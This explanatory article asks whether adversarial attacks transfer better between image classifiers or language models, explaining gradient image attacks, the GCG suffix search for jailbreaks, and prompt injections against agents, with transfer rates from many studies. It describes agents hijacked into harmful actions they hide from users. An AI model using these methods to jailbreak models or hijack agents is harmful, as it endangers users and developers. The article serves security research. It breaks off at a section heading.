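# Do adversarial attacks transfer more between language models or between image classifiers?

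## How attacks on images and on text are made and transferred

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model deliberately changes the model's input to cause a wrong or forbidden output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example for a classifier is typically a photograph with faint noise added, so that the classifier mislabels a washing machine that a person can still recognize. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are vulnerable to similar attacks. In these, the attacker alters text, usually to get output that the developer trained the model not to produce.

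Some adversarial examples also work on models that were not used to make them. This is called transfer, and it weakens the protection that secrecy gives. An attacker can prepare an attack on a model whose weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) are public, then use it against a closed commercial model. For this reason, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes open-weight models as a feasible route into closed systems in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attacks on images were already transferring a decade ago. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed perturbed pictures of a washer and viewed them through a phone app whose image-recognition model they had not used to build the attack. The app recognised the clean picture but mislabelled the perturbed ones. If attacks transfer less readily between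 language models than between image classifiers, keeping weights private gives some protection. Otherwise, a single weakness found in a public model threatens many products at once.

### Access, goals and the transfer rate

A transfer attack involves at least two models. The attacker builds an adversarial example on the source model, also called the surrogate, and then tries it unchanged on the target model. The attacker has white-box access to the source model, which means they know its architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each number in the input increases. The target model is a black box. NIST defines black-box access as ranging from no knowledge of the model to the ability to send queries and read the answers. It uses "gray-box" for cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who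 knows the architecture but not the weights.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of black-box attack. Some search for an adversarial example by querying the target and using its confidence scores or final labels, while transfer attacks build the example without contacting the target.

An attacker who lacks a suitable public model can train one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes such an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. In one version, the attackers began with 150 images of digits. They generated synthetic inputs, had the remote classifier label them, trained a local substitute on those labels and used the substitute to build adversarial examples. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24 per cent of its inputs under this attack,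 according to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016). The substitute can be much simpler than a neural network. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used logistic regression, trained with 800 queries. Amazon's hosted classifier then misclassified 96.19 per cent of the adversarial inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94 per cent.

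Percentages of this sort are transfer rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack achieves its goal, and the transfer rate is that share on the target model, for inputs built on the source model. For image attacks that want any wrong label, Wang and colleagues write it as

ASR(A) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y]

where A is the set of adversarial examples, f is the target model, x′ is one of the examples and y is its true label. The bracket contributes 1 when the target gets the label wrong and 0 when it gets it right, so if 400 examples out of 1,000 fool the target, the transfer rate is 40 per cent. Papernot and colleagues define transfer a little differently. They ask whether the target's answer changes between the clean input and the altered one, so an image that the target mislabelled from the start does not count merely because the same error persists.

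An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular output chosen in advance. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also pushed each image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, which produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. Targeted attacks also take more work, and in their benchmark Wang and colleagues allow them 300 rounds of computation per image, compared with ten for untargeted attacks.

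A universal attack is a single perturbation or string meant to work on many inputs. An attack is transferable if it also works on models other than the one it was made for. An attack can have either property without the other, or it can have both. NIST describes small universal image perturbations, discovered by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, that also worked across different network architectures.

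### Images: a small change to every pixel

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers, usually a brightness from 0 to 255 for each pixel in each of three colours. The attacker may change all of these numbers, but each only slightly, so that a person sees the same picture. Let x be the original image, y its correct label, f the source model and L the loss, a measure of error that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker's problem is then to

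maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Image researchers often set the budget, ε (epsilon), at 16 on the 255-point scale. Kurakin and colleagues stayed at or below 16 because viewers perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

For a deep network nobody can solve this problem exactly at reasonable cost, but a cheap approximation works well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as if it were linear close to the image. On a linear function the best use of the budget is to move every value by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

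x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. This is the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would fool the model.

For example, four grey pixels might have brightness 120, 64, 200 and 33, and the gradient of the loss at those pixels might be 0.03, −0.01, −0.02 and 0.04. With ε = 4, the attacker adds 4 where the gradient is positive and subtracts 4 where it is negative, which gives 124, 60, 196 and 37. Every pixel changes by the same amount, but changes at pixels with larger gradients raise the loss more. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by 4 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.4. The loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the correct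 label's probability, in which case this rise lowers a probability of 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

A real photograph has far more pixels, but each one matters far less. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If the gradient averages 0.00001 in size per value, the same step of 4 adds about 6 to the loss, again on the linear approximation, and divides the probability of the correct label by roughly 400. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because the damage grows with the number of input values while the largest change to any single value stays fixed. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the loss mostly cancel out.

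The loss of a real network curves, so one long step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues replaced it with several short ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ), starting from x₀ = x.

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attacker computes a new gradient at every step. "Clip" moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. With ε = 4 and α = 1, the first pixel in the example rises from 120 to 121 in the first step. It may later decrease if its gradient changes sign, but it always stays between 116 and 124. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

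The iterated attack is much stronger than the one-step attack on the source model. Kurakin and colleagues tested both on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest perturbation size, but larger perturbations helped little until the noise was heavy enough to spoil the image for people too. The iterated attacks found finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often. However, Wang and colleagues report that the plain iterated attack transfers poorly to other models. Many later methods modify it, for instance by averaging gradients over successive steps, to make its results less specific to one model.

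### Text: a search over tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To write, it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the sequence so far, chooses one, appends it and repeats the process. An attacker has to replace one token with another and can't make a change as small as brightening a pixel by four units, so a person reading the prompt can see the difference.

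Attacks on chatbots also differ from attacks on image classifiers in what they target. Developers first train a language model on very large amounts of text, which gives it general abilities, including some they do not want the public to use. They then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour and on human judgements of its answers, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning curbs the unwanted abilities without necessarily removing them, so an attack can succeed just by getting past the refusal.

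Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known automated way of doing so, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG. The attacker leaves the request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it. Such a string is an optimised suffix, and it usually looks like nonsense. To search for one, the attacker needs a quantity to improve, and Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the model opens its reply with a particular compliant phrase. Write q for the request, s for the suffix and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the tokens of that opening. Then

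p(r | q, s) = p(r₁ | q, s) · p(r₂ | q, s, r₁) · … · p(rₙ | q, s, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

and the loss is −log p(r | q, s), which the attacker tries to make as small as possible.

The attack targets only the opening of the model's reply because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Prescribing a full answer word for word would also rule out other answers that would serve the attacker equally well, and it would tie the suffix to a single request.

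In each round of the search, the attacker uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would fall if the token at each position in the suffix were swapped for any other in the vocabulary. The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a token is a larger change. The attacker therefore uses it only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Without a shortlist there would be too many swaps to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a suffix of ten positions allow about half a million single swaps per round. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked similarly but fixed one position in advance and compared swaps only there. By comparing swaps across all positions, Zou and colleagues raised the share of cases in which the attacked model produced the exact target text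 from 25 to 88 per cent.

To make a suffix universal, the attacker sums the losses for many different requests and searches for one string that lowers the total. Zou and colleagues also summed losses over several source models, hoping that a string that works on several models would work on others.

### Readable attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Many attacks on language models are plain-language attacks, which are readable and work through their meaning. NIST sorts the hand-written ones by the weakness they exploit. Some pit the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a role. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but its refusal training hardly covered, such as a less common language.

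Software can write plain-language attacks as well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model drafts attacks, a second scores the target's responses, and the first uses the scores to revise its drafts. The resulting attacks are coherent prose. So an optimised suffix differs from a plain-language attack in that its effect does not depend on a meaning a person could read in it. This difference may matter a good deal for transfer, since two models that both understand English share at least the ability to interpret a plain-language attack.

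Attacks on language models also differ in who attacks whom. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to redirect what the model does. The attacker is usually a third party, and the user is the victim. Injections are possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no firm barrier between the text it should obey and the text it should only process. They matter most for agents, which are language models that can act through other software. Hofer and colleagues tested agents in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems, and counted an injection as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending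 an unauthorised email. Both jailbreaks and injections can be either nonsensical or readable.

### The early history of transfer

Attacks on trained filters go back at least to work on spam detection in 2004, but the study of transfer between neural networks starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, whose 2013 paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks* also coined the term "adversarial example". They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and built adversarial examples on a network from the first half. A network trained on the second half misclassified only 5.9 per cent of them, but 43 per cent when the perturbations were enlarged, against under 3 per cent for random noise of the same strength. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the first explanation, that models trained for the same task learn similar weights and so are misled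 by perturbations in the same direction. They showed that when a deep network and a much simpler classifier both erred on an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues extended the finding to other kinds of model, including decision trees and support vector machines, and used it to attack commercial services. Work on language models followed in 2023, when Zou and colleagues tested suffixes built on small open models against leading chatbots. They reported success rates ranging from as much as 84 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 2.1 per cent on Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

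## The case that image attacks transfer better

Image perturbations and optimised suffixes are both found by a search guided by the gradient of a source model, and among attacks of this kind, those on images clearly transfer better. The best perturbations now fool undefended classifiers on more than 90 per cent of pictures, even when the target works quite differently from the source. Optimised suffixes do well against some older chatbots, but those that researchers tried on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always failed.

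### Image perturbations on undefended classifiers

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the best evidence on images because it tests many attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The pixel budget was the usual 16, and the iterated attacks took ten steps. They generated the attack images using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which examines a picture by sliding small filters across it. They then tested the images on seven undefended classifiers that were not used to make them. Three are also convolutional, including VGG-16. The other four are vision transformers, such as ViT, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

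The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four of the attacks. The last column is the average of the benchmark's figures for all seven unseen classifiers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average, seven unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Iterated attack with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
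| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 |

Momentum averages gradients over successive steps. MEF looks for a perturbed image whose close neighbours also fool the source model, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of the image. All four attacks fool the source model almost every time and differ only in their success on the other classifiers, so success on the source is a poor predictor of transfer. On ViT, for example, the rate rises from 7.5 to 90.6 per cent, which is the lowest rate OPS gets on any of the seven.

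The one-step attack fools ResNet-50 on only 49.2 per cent of the images, about half as often as the iterated attack, but it fools all seven unseen classifiers more often than the iterated attack does. On VGG-16, it succeeds on 54.6 per cent of the images, compared with 36.5 per cent for the iterated attack. The extra steps improve the perturbation against ResNet-50 by exploiting details that other networks do not share, which Wang and colleagues call overfitting to the source model.

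The top figure depends heavily on one method, OPS. Among the other attacks of the same two broad kinds (those that change how the gradient is calculated and those that transform the image first), the best rate on ViT is MEF's 68.4 per cent, but MEF exceeds 80 per cent on six of the seven classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks transfer worse than an older one called variance tuning, and they blame the practice of comparing new methods only with weak rivals. All these rates are for untargeted attacks, which are easier than targeted ones.

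### Optimised strings from 2019 to 2023

Gradient search over text is older than GCG. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers, short token sequences that would cause a chosen error when placed in front of any input. As in GCG, they used the gradient to find candidate token swaps. They then tested the triggers on models that had not been part of the search.

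Some of these early triggers transferred very well. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues built one-word triggers on two models and tried them on a third, which represented words differently. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, each of the five best words cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9 per cent to about 1 per cent or less. On pairs where it does neither, accuracy fell from 83.0 per cent to between 13.6 and 28.9 per cent. No image attack in the benchmark does better than the first result.

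That success is limited evidence because the attack exploited an accidental association that all three models had learned from the same dataset. The trigger words appeared unusually often with one label in the training data. Wallace and colleagues could even find working triggers without any gradient search, by picking the words most strongly associated with the label they wanted.

Transfer was much weaker on a second task, which had no such shortcut. The model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and the trigger had to make it return an answer the attacker had chosen. On the model they were built on, triggers succeeded for 31.6 to 48.3 per cent of questions, depending on the type of question. On three other models they succeeded for 4.2 to 49.7 per cent, with an average of about 18. Wallace and colleagues also noticed that triggers overfitted to the source model. Deleting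 some tokens from a trigger always made it less effective on that model but could make it more effective on others. For "why" questions, a shortened trigger raised the success rate on one target model from 49.7 to 72.9 per cent.

In two further results from this period, text triggers transferred to a larger model and to a different architecture. A trigger built on the smallest public version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produced explicitly racist text in 63 per cent of samples from that model and 58 per cent from a version three times as large. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), triggers built on an LSTM, an older type of network, cut the accuracy of a classifier based on the transformer BERT by 14 to 51 per cent.

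Zou and colleagues made the first broad measurements of how well attacks transfer to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They optimised two suffixes on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and a third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, together. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 harmful requests they had not used in the optimisation. The rates below are again in per cent.

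| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's well-known claim of success rates up to 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is close to the GPT-3.5 figure in the last row. The attack succeeded only about half as often on GPT-4. The last row also uses a looser test than the others, counting a request as a success if any of the three suffixes works, or if all three joined together work. For PaLM-2, a Google model, Zou and colleagues drew eight replies to each input and counted the attack as successful if any one of them complied. A single short suffix stayed below 50 per cent on all five models, although a suffix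 optimised on the smaller Vicuna alone worked on that model for 98 of 100 new requests.

The attack transferred least to Claude 2, where it succeeded on about 8 of the 388 requests even with four strings to choose from. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the success rate against Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent but barely changed it against Claude 2. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment with 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer overall and little transfer to GPT-4.

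### Optimised strings on later models

Later attacks were stronger, but the models they targeted also improved. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) adds a term to the GCG loss that rewards strings for directly switching off the model's refusal behaviour. This raised the success rate on the open model Llama-3 from 2 to over 56 per cent. The same strings transferred less well to each newer GPT model, succeeding 86 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 36 per cent on GPT-4 and 22 per cent on GPT-4o.

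Transfer between open models is uneven in a similar way. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than Qwen's worked on Llama, although Llama was the better protected of the two. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested every pairing of five open models with 100 harmful requests. Suffixes built on other models never worked on Llama-2, but they worked on up to 4 per cent of requests to Qwen2.5 and 33 to 44 per cent of requests to Mistral. Here too, the suffixes from a hard target, Llama-2, transferred best.

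Rates like these can depend on where the attack string sits in the request, a detail with no counterpart in images. Eddoubi and colleagues also moved each finished string from the end of the request to the beginning, and counted a success if either position worked. For strings built on Llama-2 and tried on Vicuna, this raised the rate from 24 to 73 per cent. Testing each string in only one position can therefore make transfer look much rarer than it would be for an attacker who tries both.

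The clearest evidence on frontier models comes from Hofer and colleagues. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to build strings that make agents carry out injected instructions, then tried the strings on seven other models without further optimisation. They used 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, keeping only pairs for which the search had found strings that worked on Qwen3-4B, so low transfer can't be explained by strings that never worked. They built some strings for a single pair and others for many pairs at once. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

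| Target model | Strings built for one pair | Strings built for many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The strings keep a good part of their effect on other Qwen models, even one almost sixty times the size of the source model. They have almost no effect on models outside the family, except that the strings built for many pairs work to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By contrast, an image perturbation made with OPS on ResNet-50 loses less than ten percentage points of effectiveness on ViT, which has a different architecture.

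The experiment doesn't fully separate two possible causes of this gap. The strings may depend on peculiarities of Qwen, or GPT-5 may be hard to attack by any method. Hofer and colleagues also optimised readable injections directly against GPT-5, and even these succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, which makes the strings' rate of below 2 per cent less striking. The classifiers in the image table had no defences, so the comparison is between transfer to undefended classifiers and transfer to some of the best-defended language models of 2025.

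*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported far more transfer to a Gemini model. Jailbreak strings built on Llama-2 with ordinary GCG succeeded on 44.8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and strings from the paper's improved search succeeded on 56.7 per cent. (The paper's description of the set-up names the smaller Flash-Lite version.) These were jailbreaks, whereas Hofer and colleagues tested injections. The prompts also included a readable instruction telling the model how to begin its reply, which may account for some of the success. When Zou and colleagues tested a similar instruction without an optimised suffix, the success rate on GPT-4 rose from 8.0 to 13.1 per cent.

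### The head start of image research

One objection is that this compares a mature field with a young one. The plain iterated attack on images dates from 2016 and transfers badly. Wang and colleagues list more than a hundred transfer attacks published since then, and without that work the image results would look poor too. GCG has been public only since 2023, and many of its successors were designed mainly to break the source model faster or more often, with transfer as a secondary goal.

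The success rates give this answer some support. When each string stays in the position it was optimised for, the success rates in the experiment by Eddoubi and colleagues average about 15 per cent across all pairs of different models, compared with 56 per cent on the source models. The plain iterated image attack averages 20 per cent on unseen classifiers, compared with nearly 100 per cent on its source. Plain GCG therefore keeps about a quarter of its success, and the plain image attack about a fifth. These averages are rough, and Mistral and Vicuna account for more than three quarters of the transferred successes between language models. Still, the averages suggest that the unimproved attacks transfer at similar rates, and that most of the gap between the fields developed later.

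Text attacks, like image attacks, can transfer worse when they are optimised for longer, a problem that image researchers learned to reduce. In Zou and colleagues' search, the transfer rate rose during the first half of the run, while the loss on the source models was falling quickly, and then declined as the search continued to make small improvements. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a related effect across requests instead of across models. Suffixes that a GCG search had left with a high loss, which would normally count as failures, worked on 71.3 per cent of other requests, while those with a low loss worked on 46.3 per cent. The sample was only 15 suffixes, but the pattern matches that of the iterated image attack, which transfers worse than the one-step attack to every unseen classifier.

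Better searches improve transfer, as we would expect if overfitting is part of the problem. Ordinary GCG follows a single string through 500 rounds. Xiao and colleagues spent the same 500 rounds on ten short searches, continued only the four most promising strings, and gave extra weight to the requests on which each string worked worst. The average transfer rate from Llama-2 to seven other models rose from 52.5 to 69.7 per cent, and the rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 43.3 to 80.5 per cent. The search also took less than half the time. They saw gains with a second source model too, although according to the caption, the standard deviations for those results are placeholders still to be filled in. *SlotGCG* (2026) spreads the optimised tokens through the request instead of adding them at the end. Its strings, built on Vicuna, transfer about as well as the original GCG suffixes or better.

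These gains are real but uneven across models. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the new search raised plain GCG's rate on Gemma-7B, an open Google model, only from 5.8 to 7.2 per cent. Their best result on that model, which combined the search with an improved version of GCG, was 26.8 per cent. The image methods MEF and OPS raised the rate on all seven undefended classifiers, none of which was as resistant to improvement as Gemma-7B.

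Text attackers also have trouble finding an input that works on the source model at all, a problem image attackers solved early. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models. With another language model judging whether the replies were harmful, the success rate was 62.6 per cent on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9 per cent on one with a billion, and 4.0 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. They kept the searches fairly short to save computing time, so longer ones might do better. But an attacker who wants a source model resembling today's large chatbots may have few working strings to transfer.

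One way round this is to produce strings in bulk. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three open models, then drew 100 new suffixes from it for each harmful request. At least one of the 100 worked for 99 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. With the same number of tries, an earlier generator succeeded on 1 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, or 22 per cent when its training suffixes came from more models. Drawing on several models seems to help, as with Zou and colleagues' addition of Guanaco.

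The 45 per cent is the success rate with 100 attempts, though, so it is a poor measure of how well any one string transfers. When Rajput and Subramanyam varied the number of tries per request on Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time with 100 tries, 48 per cent with 15, and 5 per cent with one. If each string independently had a 5 per cent chance of working, the results would be similar, with at least one of 15 succeeding 54 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵) and at least one of 100 succeeding more than 99 per cent of the time.

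If all requests were equally hard and the tries independent, each string would need only about a 0.6 per cent chance of working to reach 45 per cent success against GPT-4o after 100 tries. The true average may be higher, because some requests are probably much easier than others. Weak individual strings hardly matter to an attacker who can send a hundred messages unnoticed, but they matter a lot for the comparison with images, because OPS reaches 90.6 per cent on ViT with one perturbed version of each picture, tried once.

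## The case that language attacks transfer better

The case for language attacks rests on those written in ordinary language. Image perturbations and optimised suffixes often depend on details of their source model, but for a readable prompt injection to work, the target only has to understand the text and tend to follow instructions. Developers train every commercial chatbot to do both. They can't fix the weakness by training agents to ignore instructions, because such agents would be useless.

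People who write attacks in plain language can also choose their source model more freely. GCG needs gradients, so it requires a model with public weights, but a person can practise on any chatbot. In two large public competitions, attacks developed on the best-defended commercial models often worked on the other models too, while attacks developed on weaker models transferred much less well.

### Strings, strategies and attackers

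Researchers use the word "transfer" for several things. An exact string transfers if it also works unchanged on another model. A strategy, such as posing as an administrator, transfers if it also works on another model with newly written text. An attacker transfers if a person or trained model that learned to attack one target can also successfully attack another.

Only the results for exact strings are comparable to the 96.5 per cent that the image attack OPS averages on unseen classifiers. The image counterpart of a strategy is an algorithm, such as the iterated gradient attack. That algorithm would fool almost any undefended classifier if the attacker reran it using that classifier's own gradients, but image researchers do not count this as transfer. For a defender, though, a strategy that works on many models may be just as worrying, because an attacker can rewrite a paragraph without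 access to the model's weights.

### Exact strings in the 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents. They attacked 13 frontier models in 41 simulated scenarios, such as sorting email, fixing code or operating a website. In each scenario, they controlled one piece of the material the agent read, for instance a marketing email or a comment in a code file. Their text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, not reveal this in its reply to the user.

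Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their separate safety filters.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on every compatible model, including its source model, the one it had first worked on. The table gives success rates in per cent for some source models.

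| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50 or more (repeat run) | 44–81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10 | 12–69 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5 | above 10 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0 | 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64 on more vulnerable models |

The best evidence that language attacks transfer well comes from attacks that first worked on Opus. They succeeded at least 44 per cent of the time on every other model, regardless of developer. Attacks often failed even when the organisers repeated them on the model they had first worked on, so a transfer rate of 50 or 60 per cent may be about as high as the attack's success rate on that original model.

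The attacks from Qwen, however, succeeded on only 1 per cent of tries against Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though people wrote them in readable language. The strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on a smaller Qwen model also succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.5. The two experiments used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that readability isn't enough to make an attack transfer to a well-defended model.

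Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that had not transferred to any closed model, about a third of the Qwen attacks in the collection. These are presumably the safest to release, but they are a misleading sample for studying transfer because the organisers chose them for not transferring.

Over the whole collection, the success rate was 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL and 2.5 per cent (about 67 attacks) on Opus. At least 22 of those 67 must have been repeats of attacks that participants had found on Opus, so the true transfer rate to Opus was at most about 1.7 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro gives a cleaner figure, because the organisers added it afterwards and no participant had attacked it. On that model, 16 per cent of the attacks worked, although some of them came from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

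The collection method probably inflates the highest transfer rates. The collection includes only successful attacks, and Opus was much harder to attack than Qwen, so we would expect attacks that succeeded on Opus to work better on other models. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, as Dziemian and colleagues point out. An attack listed under Opus may therefore have already succeeded on several other models, whereas in the image benchmark the attacker never queried the target models.

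The Opus sample is also small, and its 44 attacks are probably not independent, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of all activity in the competition. But the average over the whole collection understates what a skilled attacker could achieve, because most of the attacks come from weaker models, and an attacker with a working attack on Opus would have no reason to use one from Qwen.

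### Other tests of exact strings

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition that produced a similar pattern. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could type to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. The organisers tried the attacks developed against each model on the others. Attacks worked best on the model they were developed against, and those developed against robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred most widely.

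Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. The optimised strings showed a similar family effect among Qwen models. How each developer trains its models seems to matter too, because a shared understanding of language alone would not explain why plain-language attacks work better within a family.

The organisers also assembled 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks caused violations in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the rate approached 100 per cent for most models. For most models, the benchmark included attacks that people had developed on that same model, so these are not pure transfer rates. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

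In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks instead of injections and controlled which model each prompt came from. They ran 13 published attack methods on four source models, including DeepSeek-v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then tried the resulting prompts on three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The table shows the average transfer rate (%) for six of the methods.

| Method | Type of attack | Average transfer rate |
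|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Template combined with a search over tokens | 43.4 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 35.8 |
| ReNeLLM | Request disguised as a harmless task | 32.3 |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual steering over several turns | 30.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | Automatic variations on known templates | 7.8 |
| CipherChat | Request in code | 3.7 |

The method with the highest rate is partly an optimised attack, so the plain-language view can't fully explain its success. Xu and colleagues attribute that success to language models' shared tendency to continue a text in the way it began. They think PAP and ReNeLLM transfer well because both give the model a seemingly harmless task that leads it into the harmful one.

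Ten of the 13 methods work on whole prompts instead of individual tokens, and they average about 22 per cent. That is close to the 20 per cent that the plain iterated image attack averages on unseen classifiers, and far below the rate for OPS. The three target models have 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how well the same prompts would work on frontier models.

The averages also reflect the choice of targets. CodeAttacker, another of the 13 methods, puts each request into a fixed code template without adapting it to any model. It succeeded about 54 per cent of the time when Xu and colleagues ran it directly on ten models, but only 18 per cent of the time in the transfer test. Since the source model has no influence on the text, the drop must come from the different targets or some other difference between the two tests, not from a failure to transfer. The same may be true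 of part of the drop for other methods.

### Strategies and trained attackers

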